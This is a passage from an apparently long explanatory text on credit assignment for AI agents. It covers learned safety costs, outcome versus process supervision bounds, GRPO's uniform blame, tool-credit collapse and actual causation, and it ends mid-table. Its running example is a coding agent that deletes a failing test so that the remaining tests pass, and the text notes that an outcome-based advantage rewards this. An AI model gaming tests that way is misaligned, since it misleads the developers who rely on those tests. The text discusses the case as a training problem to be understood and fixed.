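Often the only reason to find the faulty step is to make an agent behave better. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) trained simulated robots to avoid unsafe behaviour using 50 trajectories known to be bad and 200 unlabelled ones, some good and some bad. The learner was never shown which moments were unsafe. The robots had to move as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit, or to reach targets without touching hazards.

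Unlike the other methods, SafeMIL puts several trajectories in each bag. It compares a bag of known bad trajectories with a bag drawn from the unlabelled ones. If a proportion *q* of the unlabelled trajectories is good, a bag of *K* contains at least one good trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*K*</sup>. With *q* = 0.3 and *K* = 8, this is about 94%.

The program learns a cost for each action in each situation, so that actions in the known bad bag cost more on average than those in the mixed bag. This relies on all bad trajectories being about equally bad. Otherwise, a mixed bag with a few very unsafe trajectories could be the one that should have the higher average cost.

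The robot then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, giving more weight to those with a low total cost. Burnwal and colleagues report a median safety result 3.7 times better than the best competing method's across all tasks. SafeMIL beat the competing methods on all three tasks with speed limits. On the three navigation tasks, it was clearly safer in one and roughly level with its competitors in the other two, though a competitor kept to the constraints better in one of those two.

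These results measure how safely the robots behaved, not whether the program assigned the cost to the right actions. To behave safely, a robot only needs a total cost that separates good trajectories from bad ones. If robots that broke the speed limit also leaned forward more, the program could assign the cost to leaning and still pick out good trajectories to imitate. The error would matter if someone later used the learned costs to judge a robot that leans forward while moving slowly.

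Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, looked at where the blame falls as well as at the robot's behaviour. Their program learns from whole trajectories that a labeller has accepted or rejected. It assumes that a violation is irreversible and estimates the probability that none has occurred yet. This estimate is a product with one factor for each step:

P(no violation in *T* steps) = *f*<sub>1</sub> × *f*<sub>2</sub> × … × *f<sub>T</sub>*

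Each factor lies between 0 and 1. If step 7 has a factor of 0.2 and the other eleven steps have factors of 0.99, the probability for the whole trajectory is about 0.18. The program uses −log *f* as the penalty for each step, which is about 1.61 for step 7 and 0.01 for every other step. A kind of step common in accepted trajectories tends to get a factor close to 1, even in rejected ones. A kind that occurs mostly in rejected trajectories gets a low factor, whether or not it caused the rejection.

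Low and colleagues tested the program on twelve simulated robot tasks. They labelled a trajectory unacceptable when its total of unsafe behaviour passed a limit, usually 25, but did not give the program the limit or the measure of unsafe behaviour. The trained robots' average total stayed below the limit on all eight tasks in the main comparison. A simpler method given the same kind of information stayed below it on three, although it used more labelled trajectories on every task.

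The learned costs tended to peak near the moment when the total crossed the limit, which is the event that changed the label. Low and colleagues present this as evidence that the program can locate a violation. But the step that takes the total from 25 to 26 may be no worse than the steps that brought it to 25. When a fault builds up gradually, no single step is at fault, and a peak at the crossing can make the last step look like the whole problem. Low and colleagues accordingly describe the learned costs as substitutes that are useful for control, not as a recovery of the true costs.

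The same program can also learn from labels on parts of a trajectory. If a labeller accepts the first 20 steps and rejects the first 40, the violation must have occurred between steps 21 and 40. Similarly, a developer could accept the first six steps of the payments trajectory and reject the whole, which would narrow the search to steps 7 to 12. At most three more checks of this kind would find the first faulty step.

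## How much more data does a learner need without step labels?

Labeling every step of an agent's work requires reading all of it, while labeling the whole attempt may take only a glance at the result. Researchers call training on step labels "process supervision" and training on the final result alone "outcome supervision." If a learner can make up for missing step labels with a modest number of extra attempts, labeling only whole attempts is the better choice.

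Two theoretical papers seem to disagree. One concludes that outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision only by a factor that grows moderately with the length of the task. The other concludes that the number of attempts needed to judge an early step grows exponentially with the number of steps after it.

### When final scores are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers a learner that must find a better agent from a fixed collection of an old agent's trajectories. Each step has a reward that the learner cannot see, and each trajectory's label is the sum of its rewards.

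The result depends on coverage, which is how well the old agent's data represent what the new agent would do. It is measured by the concentrability coefficient:

*C* = the largest value of *d*<sub>new</sub>(*s*, *a*) / *d*<sub>old</sub>(*s*, *a*)

Here *d*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that an agent reaches situation *s* at a given step and takes action *a* there. The maximum runs over all steps, situations and actions. A large *C* means the new agent often does something the old agent rarely did.

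Suppose the old agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions at each of twelve steps, while the new agent always takes the first action. If earlier choices do not affect later situations, the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take the first action at each step, so *C* is 2. But the old agent has only a 1 in 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 chance of taking the first action at all twelve steps, so the same ratio for whole trajectories is 4,096.

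Because outcome labels describe whole trajectories, researchers had expected learning from them to depend on the larger ratio. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that the smaller one is enough. Their learner looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each action in each situation a score, whose totals best fit the labels. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes them to any algorithm designed for process supervision. With *n* trajectories of *H* steps, the error in the predicted score of a new agent is at most of the order of:

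*H*<sup>3/2</sup> × √(*C* × log(|*R*|/*δ*) / *n*)

|*R*| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If the task becomes twice as long and coverage stays the same, eight times as many trajectories keep this bound where it was.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, later calculated more exactly how much extra data is needed. When each label is the sum of a trajectory's step rewards, a learner that doesn't see the individual rewards needs about *H* times as much data in the worst case, where *H* is the number of steps. For a task of 100 steps, that is roughly a hundred times as many trajectories.

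### Why the errors cannot hide

A learned reward function could fit the totals with errors that cancel, such as scoring step 3 too high by 0.5 and step 9 too low by 0.5. A new agent that behaved differently at step 9 would then get the wrong total.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie limit this danger with their change of trajectory measure lemma. They assume that what happens next depends only on the current situation and not on the route to it (the Markov property). Suppose the old agent often reaches a certain situation midway through the task, by several routes. The data will then combine different routes with the same continuations. If the error built up before the situation varied from route to route, the error afterwards could not cancel it every time, and some totals would be wrong.

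So if the totals are accurate, the error before each common situation must be nearly the same on every route. The old agent must rarely meet exceptions, and coverage limits how much more often the new agent can meet them. Up to constants and logarithms, the average squared error on the new agent's trajectories is at most *H*<sup>3</sup>*C* times the error on the old agent's.

### Turning final results into step scores

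If a learner can start an agent from the middle of a task, it can estimate how each step changes the chance of success. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie compare two step rewards based on such estimates, the Q-value and the advantage. The Q-value of an action is the expected final result if the agent takes that action and then continues as usual. The advantage is the Q-value minus the expected result before the agent chose the action.

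Suppose an agent can start with a quick patch or a rewrite, and chooses by a coin toss. The patch works 60% of the time whatever the agent does next. After a rewrite, one edit always works and every other edit fails, and the agent currently finds the right one 10% of the time. Overall, it succeeds 35% of the time.

| Course of action | Total Q-value | Total advantage | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
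| Patch | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 60% |
| Rewrite, then the right edit | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 | 100% |

Adding up Q-values favours the patch because the sum includes its 60% chance of success twice. Advantages measure only the changes, so their total is always the chance of success minus the 35% that the agent started with. An agent that maximises total advantage therefore also maximises the real result, whichever agent supplies the advantages. Maximising total Q-values can fail to do this. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie construct a task in which the resulting agent falls short of the best score by at least a third of the maximum.

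An advantage is only as reliable as the final result used to calculate it. For example, if success means that all remaining tests pass, deleting the failing yen test has a large positive advantage.

### How the signal fades

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies the problem in factories as well as AI. A silicon wafer may go through fifty stages of production before a final test, and a failed test does not identify the stage that damaged the wafer.

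Emadi distinguishes three kinds of supervision. In each, the learner sees everything that happened and whether the final result was good. Outcome supervision provides only this, process supervision adds a verdict on every step, and partial supervision adds one on every *k*-th step.

A mistake at an early step changes the chance of a good result, but later steps reduce this effect. Suppose that at each step, sound work has a 5% chance of becoming faulty and faulty work has a 5% chance of being repaired. Each further step then makes the current state of the work weaker evidence of whether it was sound at the start.

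Emadi measures this with the χ² divergence, which expresses how easily a learner can use data to distinguish two possibilities. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* when the step was sound and *q* when it was faulty, the divergence is (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> / (*q*(1 − *q*)). The contraction coefficient *η* is the largest share of the divergence that can remain after one step. In the 5% example, *η* is (1 − 2 × 0.05)<sup>2</sup> = 0.81, so at most 12% of the divergence remains after ten steps.

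Let Δ<sup>2</sup> be the divergence immediately after step *t* of *H*. Emadi's decay bound is:

divergence in the final result ≤ *η*<sup>*H*−*t*</sup> × Δ<sup>2</sup>

As the divergence shrinks, the number of results needed to detect it grows in proportion to 1/(*η*<sup>*H*−*t*</sup>Δ<sup>2</sup>). Solving for the number of remaining steps gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which *n* final results can still reveal whether a step was faulty:

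*H*<sub>crit</sub> ≈ ln(*n*Δ<sup>2</sup>) / ln(1/*η*)

In Emadi's example of a fifty-stage factory, Δ<sup>2</sup> is 0.2 and there are 10,000 test wafers, so ln(*n*Δ<sup>2</sup>) = ln(2,000) ≈ 7.60. If *η* is 0.85, the horizon is 7.60 / 0.163, or about 47 steps, so final tests can't judge the earliest stages. If *η* is 0.90, the horizon is 7.60 / 0.105, or about 72 steps, and Emadi concludes that final tests are enough. But the general theorem shows only that steps beyond the horizon can't be judged. The proof that nearer steps can be judged covers a simplified problem with two known alternatives.

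With *η* = 0.85 and Δ<sup>2</sup> = 0.2, a learner would need about 16 final results to detect the wrong edit at step 5 of the twelve-step payments trajectory. For the same edit at step 5 of a 200-step trajectory, it would need about 290 trillion.

### More attempts or more checks

Running the agent many times from the same starting point may recover less of the signal than the number of runs suggests, because the results are often correlated, for example when all the runs inherit the same early mistake. If each pair of runs has correlation *ρ*, then *W* runs provide only as much information as *W* / (1 + (*W* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/*ρ*. With *ρ* = 0.2, ten runs are equivalent to 3.6 independent runs, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8.

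Even the maximum of five would extend the horizon only from 47 steps to about 57, because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the number of runs. When Emadi tested a language model on school mathematics problems, the correlation was about 0.49, and extra runs stopped helping once the total was equivalent to 2.2 independent runs.

Checks during the task help much more, because the signal from a step only has to last until the next check. The hardest step to judge is the one with the longest wait for a check. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout, the best schedule spaces the checks evenly, and a task of *H* steps needs at least *H*/*H*<sub>crit</sub> − 1 of them, rounded up. For example, a 200-step task with *H*<sub>crit</sub> = 47 needs four, at steps 40, 80, 120 and 160. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, evenly spaced checks gave a worst-case error 40–47% lower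 than checks placed early, late or at random.

If some steps blur the signal more than others, each check should come as late as the data allow. With the same 10,000 results, checks are needed about every 21 steps where *η* is 0.7, but only every 72 steps where it is 0.9. A developer could therefore check more often where an agent tries many different approaches and less often during routine work.

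Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They divide each trajectory into *m* segments and give the learner one verdict per segment. If the verdicts are pass or fail, the reward the learner loses during training is proportional to exp(*Hr*/(2*m*)), where *H* is the number of steps and *r* is the largest possible reward for a step. For 200 steps and *r* = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 with one verdict and 7.4 with five. Another factor in the loss grows with the number of segments, but only as its square root.

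In Liu and colleagues' model, a long segment can have a total so high or low that it almost always gets the same verdict, so the verdict carries little information. Numerical scores don't have this problem, and the number of segments hardly matters when they are used. The learner was also allowed to choose where to divide each trajectory, but equal segments still gave the best guarantee.

### Why both results can hold

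Emadi attributes the difference from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's result to coverage. Their bound is useful when *C* stays moderate, but *C* may grow exponentially with the number of steps in a long task where any step can fail. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in about one in 38,000 attempts. A perfect agent succeeds every time, so the ratio at the last step is about 38,000.

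Long tasks for language-model agents resemble this case. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that when a language model's situation includes all the text so far, coverage of steps essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories. In the coin-toss example, *C* would then rise from 2 to 4,096.

This problem gets worse the more the agent changes. If a new agent is 1% more likely than the old one to take each of its 200 actions, the ratio for the whole trajectory is only about 7. If it is 10% more likely, the ratio is about 190 million. Making small updates and collecting fresh data after each one may therefore avoid the worst of the problem.

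However, good coverage is not always enough. Ren and Xie examined tasks in which the label is "good" only if every step succeeds, which is also the standard assumption in multiple-instance learning. They proved that a learner may need on the order of 2<sup>*H*</sup> trajectories even when *C* is at most 2. If only one of two actions is right at each step and the old agent picks either with equal probability, almost every trajectory fails, so the labels give almost no information about which actions were right. A sum of step rewards would still show how many were right.

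Failures that common are a worst case. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) shows in a simplified language model that the number of graded answers needed for a problem grows with 1/*α*, where *α* is the original model's chance of answering correctly. For an agent that repairs the payments bug in two of eight attempts, 1/*α* is only 4. On problems where the model does little better than guess, *α* shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer, so the number of graded answers needed grows exponentially. Verdicts on each step remove this exponential growth.

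Emadi also mentions independent work that proved an exponential gap between outcome and step feedback. The description fits *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025). Its example has only two steps, but the rewards depend on *d* features. The data needed grow roughly as *d*<sup>2</sup> with step rewards and exponentially in *d* without them, so even a short task can be hard to learn if the rule behind the reward is complicated. The paper also finds that when a suitable form of coverage holds, a learner that gathers its own data does almost as well with final results as with step rewards.

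The two original papers also address different problems. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie want an agent that scores well, while Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was faulty. At the edge of the critical horizon with 10,000 results, the remaining divergence is 0.0001, so a fault at that step changes the chance of success by at most half a percentage point. If only success matters, misjudging such a step does little harm. But if the step sent a customer's data to the wrong person, the developer would still want to know it was faulty.

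A reader of the whole record can object to such a step whatever the final result, and the signal from that label need not fade in the same way. Suppose a fault can never be undone, any fault makes the trajectory bad, and each step has a 5% chance of adding one. Then *η* is 0.95, and the critical horizon in Emadi's example rises to about 148 steps. If no other step could be at fault, the signal would not fade at all.

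### A good agent with the wrong rule

None of these theorems determines how the learner describes the forbidden act. Suppose the developer's objection amounts to a reward of −1 for deleting the failing test. Another reward function could give 0 for the deletion and −1 for whatever the agent does next. Unless the deletion is the last step, a trajectory gets the same total reward under both functions, so the learner can't distinguish them with any number of trajectory-level labels.

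With either function, an agent that plans ahead will learn not to delete the test. But the second function assigns the fault to step 8, where the agent runs the remaining tests, so it would mislead a developer who used it to find the faulty step.

The guarantees also depend on coverage, so they do not rule out the mistake described earlier, in which the learner blames the tidying that always follows a deleted test. If a new agent deletes a test without tidying, the denominator in *C* is zero and the bound is infinite, because the old agent never did this.

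Process supervision would identify which of the two steps was bad, but not which property made it bad. In the theorems, a step label is a score for one action in one situation, and the learner still has to decide which other actions deserve the same score.

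## What do agents learn to avoid when every step of a failure is penalised?

The theorems on outcome supervision describe what a learner could achieve by making the best use of final results. Many developers of language-model agents use a cruder method that penalises every step of a failed attempt equally, without trying to work out which step caused the failure.

### How GRPO shares out the blame

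This method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A group typically contains 4 to 16 attempts at the same task, such as the eight attempts at the payments bug, which had advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage and assigns it to every token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote in that attempt. It then changes the model so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

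In symbols, if attempt *i* has score *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the group has average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then:

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *μ*) / *σ*

change in the model ∝ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *A<sub>i</sub>* × Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ∇ log *π*(*y<sub>i,t</sub>*)

Here *π*(*y<sub>i,t</sub>*) is the probability the model gave to token *t* of attempt *i*, and ∇ log *π* is the direction to change the model's parameters in order to raise that probability. The advantage *A<sub>i</sub>* doesn't depend on *t*, so it is the same for every token in the attempt.

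*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this from two simplifications. First, the only reward comes at the end, so every token in an attempt leads to the same score. Second, GRPO has no critic, a second model that estimates the expected result at each point of an attempt. It uses the group's average score instead, which estimates the expected result only at the start.

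Suppose the agent has a 25% chance of repairing the payments bug when it begins, and a 5% chance after the wrong edit at step 5. An accurate critic could assign −0.20 to that edit and zero to the harmless steps before it. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO assigns −0.25 to each of the twelve steps. *My FAULT* (2026) compared such penalties with the step that a language-model judge marked as decisive in each of 300 failed trajectories, and found GRPO close to random at identifying that step.

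*TRIAGE* (2026) points out that uniform credit punishes useful exploration in failed attempts and reinforces redundant or harmful actions in successful ones. If all the attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero, so an agent that deletes the yen test in all eight attempts and fails each time learns nothing from them.

### What averaging corrects

A sound step in a failed attempt is discouraged only in that attempt. In a successful one, the same step is encouraged. Suppose the agent begins by searching the code half the time and by guessing which file to open the other half. It succeeds after 40% of its searches and 10% of its guesses, or 25% overall. Before the division by *σ*, a success has an advantage of +0.75 and a failure −0.25, so the average advantages are:

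- searching: 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15
- guessing: 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15

GRPO penalises most of the searches but encourages searching on average. For a step that appears in every attempt, such as reading the bug report, the positive and negative advantages cancel. In the group with two successes and six failures, the step's total advantage is 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding.

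This requires enough attempts. If a group of eight contains four searches, there is a 13% chance that all four fail, and then the group provides no evidence in favour of searching.

Averaging over more attempts does not stop a sound step from being penalised if the agent handles its consequences badly, because the average measures how often the agent, as it currently behaves, succeeds after that step. In the example of the patch and the rewrite, rewriting the code had a negative advantage only because the agent seldom found the right edit afterwards.

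The calculation also treats each situation separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations. Penalising a sentence in one attempt can therefore make similar sentences less likely elsewhere.

### When tool calls take the blame

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) investigates a decline that several teams had noticed in agents trained this way. The agents improve at first, then get worse, sometimes ending up below models trained without tools. The researchers reproduced the decline in a 3-billion-parameter model that could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. Its validation accuracy peaked at 38.95% after 200 training steps and fell to 26.64% by step 500, compared with 35% for a model trained without tools.

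They added up the advantages of all the tokens that formed tool calls. In the version of GRPO they studied, each attempt's score counts once for every turn the agent took, so the advantages balance out over turns. They need not balance out over tool tokens. For a group with both correct and wrong attempts, the total is:

tool credit = (*M* × *σ* / *N*) × (*m*<sub>correct</sub> − *m*<sub>wrong</sub>)

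*M* is the number of turns in the group, *N* is the number of tokens, and *m* is the average number of tool tokens per turn. Since *M*, *σ* and *N* are positive, tool credit is negative exactly when wrong attempts contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones. The success rate affects the size of the credit but not its sign.

Take four attempts of four turns each. Three are correct and use 10 tool tokens per turn, and one is wrong and uses 30. The average score is 0.75, so the advantages are +0.25 and −0.75, leaving out the division by *σ*, which would not change the sign:

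| Attempts | Tool tokens | Advantage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 3 × 40 = 120 | +0.25 | +30 |
| One wrong | 120 | −0.75 | −90 |
| Total | 240 | | −60 |

Most attempts succeeded with the help of tools, yet the penalties on tool calls outweigh the encouragement. If the wrong attempt had also used 10 tool tokens per turn, the total would have been zero.

Longer failures add to the effect because the training program averages over tokens, which gives long attempts more weight than short ones. Suppose each correct attempt in the example is 200 tokens long and the wrong one is 1,000. Tool calls then make up 20% of each correct attempt and 12% of the wrong one. If all four attempts had equal weight, the total would depend on these shares and would be positive: 3 × 0.20 × 0.25 − 0.12 × 0.75 = +0.06.

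The researchers made both calculations for 500 training batches. In 368 of them (73.6%), tool credit was positive under equal weighting and negative under length weighting. The reverse happened in five. These figures compare two weightings of the same batches, not different stages of training, and they don't show that equal weighting is the right standard. Length weighting matches Mishra and colleagues' derivation, in which the gradient adds up all the tokens of an attempt without dividing by its length.

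Retries help explain why failures contain so many tool calls. In an evaluation at step 500, the model called a tool again in the next turn after 89.4% of first calls that failed to run, but after only 11.9% of those that ran properly. If the final answer is wrong, GRPO penalises the failed call and the retry alike, even if the retry worked. A coding agent that mistypes the test command, corrects it, and later makes a wrong edit gets the same penalty for the typo and the correction.

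The agent kept using tools even though its tool credit was negative. The share of attempts with at least one tool call rose slightly, from an average of 67.8% in the first 200 steps to 72.1% in the remaining 300. Over the same periods, the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4% to 48.4%.

So negative tool credit doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to avoid tools. The total combines penalties from many different situations, and it doesn't determine how the probability of any particular call changes. The researchers did not separate useful calls from useless ones, so it is unclear whether the model lost the useful ones in particular. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because failed calls lead to retries, which make tool credit more negative.

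A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters did stop using tools almost entirely when the researchers trained it with ReTool, another method that rewards only final answers. Over the first 100 steps, it used tools in 1.5% of its attempts. But this model was already poor at using them. Before training, instructions to use tools had cut its average accuracy from 21.0% to 5.5%, so it may have learned, correctly, that tools were not helping.

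### Removing the negative total

The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts. When the total advantage of the tool tokens in a group is negative, one part raises each token's advantage by the same amount to bring the total to zero. In the example with four attempts, the average over the 240 tool tokens is −0.25, so TACA adds 0.25 to each. Tool tokens in the correct attempts go from +0.25 to +0.50, and those in the wrong attempt from −0.75 to −0.50. A useful call in the wrong attempt still gets the same penalty as a useless one.

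Another part compares attempts at the same problem with and without tools. If the attempts with tools score better, it encourages the tokens that begin a tool call and discourages those that begin a direct answer. The third part stores tool calls from correct attempts and trains the model to reproduce them.

TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for all four models in the study. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, improved from 28.6% to 33.2%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a suitable product, TACA raised the success rate from 56.8% to 67.2%. GiGPO, a competing method that compares actions taken in the same situation, reached 65.0%.

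Leaving out any one part of TACA lowered the smaller model's average accuracy by about three percentage points. This supports the idea that negative tool credit does harm, but TACA also adds new training on successful calls, so removing penalties can't account for the whole gain. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test how much the results vary between training runs.

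### Useful searches in failed attempts

Some of the sound steps in a failed attempt can be recognised because they also appear in a successful one. *TAPO* (Dong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions about pictures by searching for images and text and by zooming in. Two attempts may make the same searches even though only one answers correctly, so GRPO encourages those searches in the successful attempt and discourages them in the failed one. More than half of the tool calls in failed attempts matched a call in a successful attempt at the same question, by a moderate standard of similarity.

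TAPO reduces the penalty on such calls:

new advantage = min(*A* + *β* × similarity × share × *A*<sub>success</sub>, 0)

The share is the proportion of successful attempts that contain a matching call, *A*<sub>success</sub> is the average advantage of the matching calls, and *β* sets how strong the correction is. Suppose the search at step 2 of a failed payments attempt has a similarity of 0.9 to searches in both successful attempts, so the share is 1. With *β* = 0.3, its advantage rises from −0.58 to −0.58 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 1 × 1.73, or about −0.11. Because the corrected advantage is capped at zero, TAPO never encourages a call in a failed attempt.

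On seven search benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 62.48% to 65.21%, but this does not prove that the matched calls had been discouraged overall. If all eight attempts made the same search, GRPO's encouragement and penalties already cancelled out, and TAPO's smaller penalties leave a net encouragement. The gain might come as much from encouraging common searches as from removing unfair penalties.

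TAPO also relies on similar tool calls serving similar purposes. Dong and colleagues argue that this is true of tools that gather information. It is less true of tools that change things, because the same command to delete a test may be right when the test is out of date and wrong when it is the only evidence of a bug. TAPO also has no success to compare with when every attempt fails.

### Text that right and wrong answers share

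Penalising wrong answers can also make correct ones less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, had small models answer each question in a mathematics set eight times. For each question that drew both right and wrong answers, they made one GRPO update, measured how the probability of the right answers had changed, and reset the model.

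The right answers should have become more likely, but for many questions their probability hardly rose, and for some it fell. When the researchers repeated the test without penalising wrong answers, the probability of the right answers rose much more, several times as much for many of the worst-affected questions.

The affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, or that were right but in the wrong format. The mathematical analysis is consistent with this, since a penalised token does more damage to a right answer when the model's internal representations of the two are more similar. The paper's remedy is to weaken the penalty on the most damaging tokens, which are often key steps of the correct reasoning.

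This makes near misses a problem for GRPO. Winston's program needed them because they isolate the one difference that matters, but GRPO penalises the whole answer, and almost all of a near miss is correct. Models can still learn more from failures that resemble correct answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports better results from wrong solutions with plausible, coherent reasoning than from ordinary wrong ones. Training on the ordinary ones often left a model worse than plain reinforcement learning did.

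An agent's correct and wrong attempts often share text at the beginning. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, followed a model that answers questions with a search engine. By training step 140, about 60% of its wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt. The probability of this first action fell faster than the second's, and the model eventually produced random, meaningless text.

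GRPO training collapsed within 300 steps for all four models in the main comparison. It stopped collapsing when the researchers added a term that counteracts any fall in the probability of actions from attempts that scored average or better. For one 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose to 48%, from a best of 35% before the collapse. The term needs no information about which step was at fault. Penalties on shared beginnings don't fully explain the collapse, since the researchers found that unfamiliar text from the search engine also lowers the probability of what the model writes next.

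### Why unmarked failures can still help

Discarding failures to avoid these problems can reduce performance. Training only on successes lowered the average performance of Deng, Ren and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model by 1.3%. Other experiments did the opposite and kept only the failures.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems using only the wrong answers, without marking the faulty step. One solved 94.0% of the test problems on the first try, compared with 93.9% when trained with GRPO. The other often did better than with GRPO when it had many tries at each problem, because it still produced varied solutions. Training only on correct answers made both models' solutions less varied.

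The explanation lies in where the probability goes. Suppose that after reading the code, the agent makes the wrong edit with probability 0.6, the right edit with 0.3, and deletes the test with 0.1. Each option has a logit, a number that the model converts into a probability. If the agent makes the wrong edit and the attempt fails, the update changes the logits in these proportions:

- wrong edit: −0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.24
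- right edit: +0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18
- deleting the test: +0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06

The penalty raises the probability of each alternative in proportion to the probability the model already gave it. If the probabilities of the right edit and the deletion had been swapped, the same penalty would mostly have promoted the deletion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on failures refines a model's existing knowledge.

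This fits the mixed results with other models. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training only on failures improved a model specialised in mathematics, but less than training on both successes and failures. It damaged a second model's reasoning and led a third to write garbled text, as the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that training only on failures was effective where a model was already strong, while training only on successes worked better on logic tasks where it was weak. Tang and colleagues also tried different weightings for the mathematics model, which did best when successes counted half as much as failures.

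Failed attempts also contain much worth learning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) describes a model trained to imitate 19,000 solutions that all had wrong final answers. Its scores improved substantially but stayed 5–10% below those of a model trained on correct solutions.

With graded scores, GRPO can encourage a failure. If four failed attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 3 out of 10, GRPO subtracts the average, 1.5, from each score. The last attempt then has a positive advantage, so every step in it becomes more likely. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by never letting the subtracted figure fall below the lowest score that counts as correct. Models trained this way learned mainly from penalised failures. Those trained on coding did better than GRPO models on mathematics, and those trained on mathematics did better on coding.

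This is some evidence that penalising whole failures doesn't have to teach a model narrow or arbitrary prohibitions. The evidence is indirect, because these experiments all measure how often a model succeeds or how likely it is to write certain text, not which class of behaviour it has learned to avoid. After training, two payments agents could fix the same number of bugs even if one had learned not to delete failing tests and the other had learned not to touch tests at all. To tell them apart, a developer would have to give both a task in which a test is out of date and should be deleted.

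## What makes one step the one at fault?

A developer who wants to penalise only the faulty step in a failed attempt needs a way to identify it. Lawyers have long used the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. If the coding agent had made the right edit at step 5, yen customers would now pay the right price, so the wrong edit caused the overcharging. If the agent had left the file's layout alone at step 9, yen customers would still pay too much, so tidying the layout did not cause the overcharging.

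### Where the but-for test fails

The test gives the wrong answer when two errors are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose the shop's code multiplied yen prices by 100 in two places, and the agent overlooked both. If it had corrected only one, customers would still have paid a hundred times too much. Neither oversight passes the test, so it seems that nothing the agent did caused the overcharging.

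A similar problem arises when a second error would have caused the same failure without the first. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw fails the test even though her rock broke the bottle.

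The test has the opposite problem when errors cause harm only in combination. Suppose the agent's edit also broke dollar payments, and the shop's systems would have rejected the edit if the agent had not deleted the automated check that caught it. Avoiding either error would have prevented the harm, so both errors pass the test. That is reasonable, but the test doesn't divide responsibility between them, and adding up their effects counts the same harm twice.

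### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an "actual cause", meaning the cause of one particular event. They updated it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It describes a situation by variables, with equations that determine how each variable depends on the others. In the 2015 version, a fact or set of facts *X* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

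- **AC1:** *X* and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2(a<sup>m</sup>):** If *X* had been different, and some set of other variables had kept the values they actually had, the outcome would not have happened.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

AC2(a<sup>m</sup>) is the but-for test, except that some facts may be held fixed. There may be no such facts, so anything that passes the ordinary but-for test is also a cause under this definition. AC3 removes irrelevant details from causes. Without it, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

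Suppose the agent deletes the yen test at step 7, and at step 8 runs a clean-up command that removes any failing tests that remain. Four variables describe what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Variable | Equation | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| *D*: the agent deletes the yen test | | 1 |
| *C*: the agent runs the clean-up command | | 1 |
| *R*: the command removes the yen test | 1 if *C* = 1 and *D* = 0 | 0 |
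| *G*: the yen test is gone | 1 if *D* = 1 or *R* = 1 | 1 |

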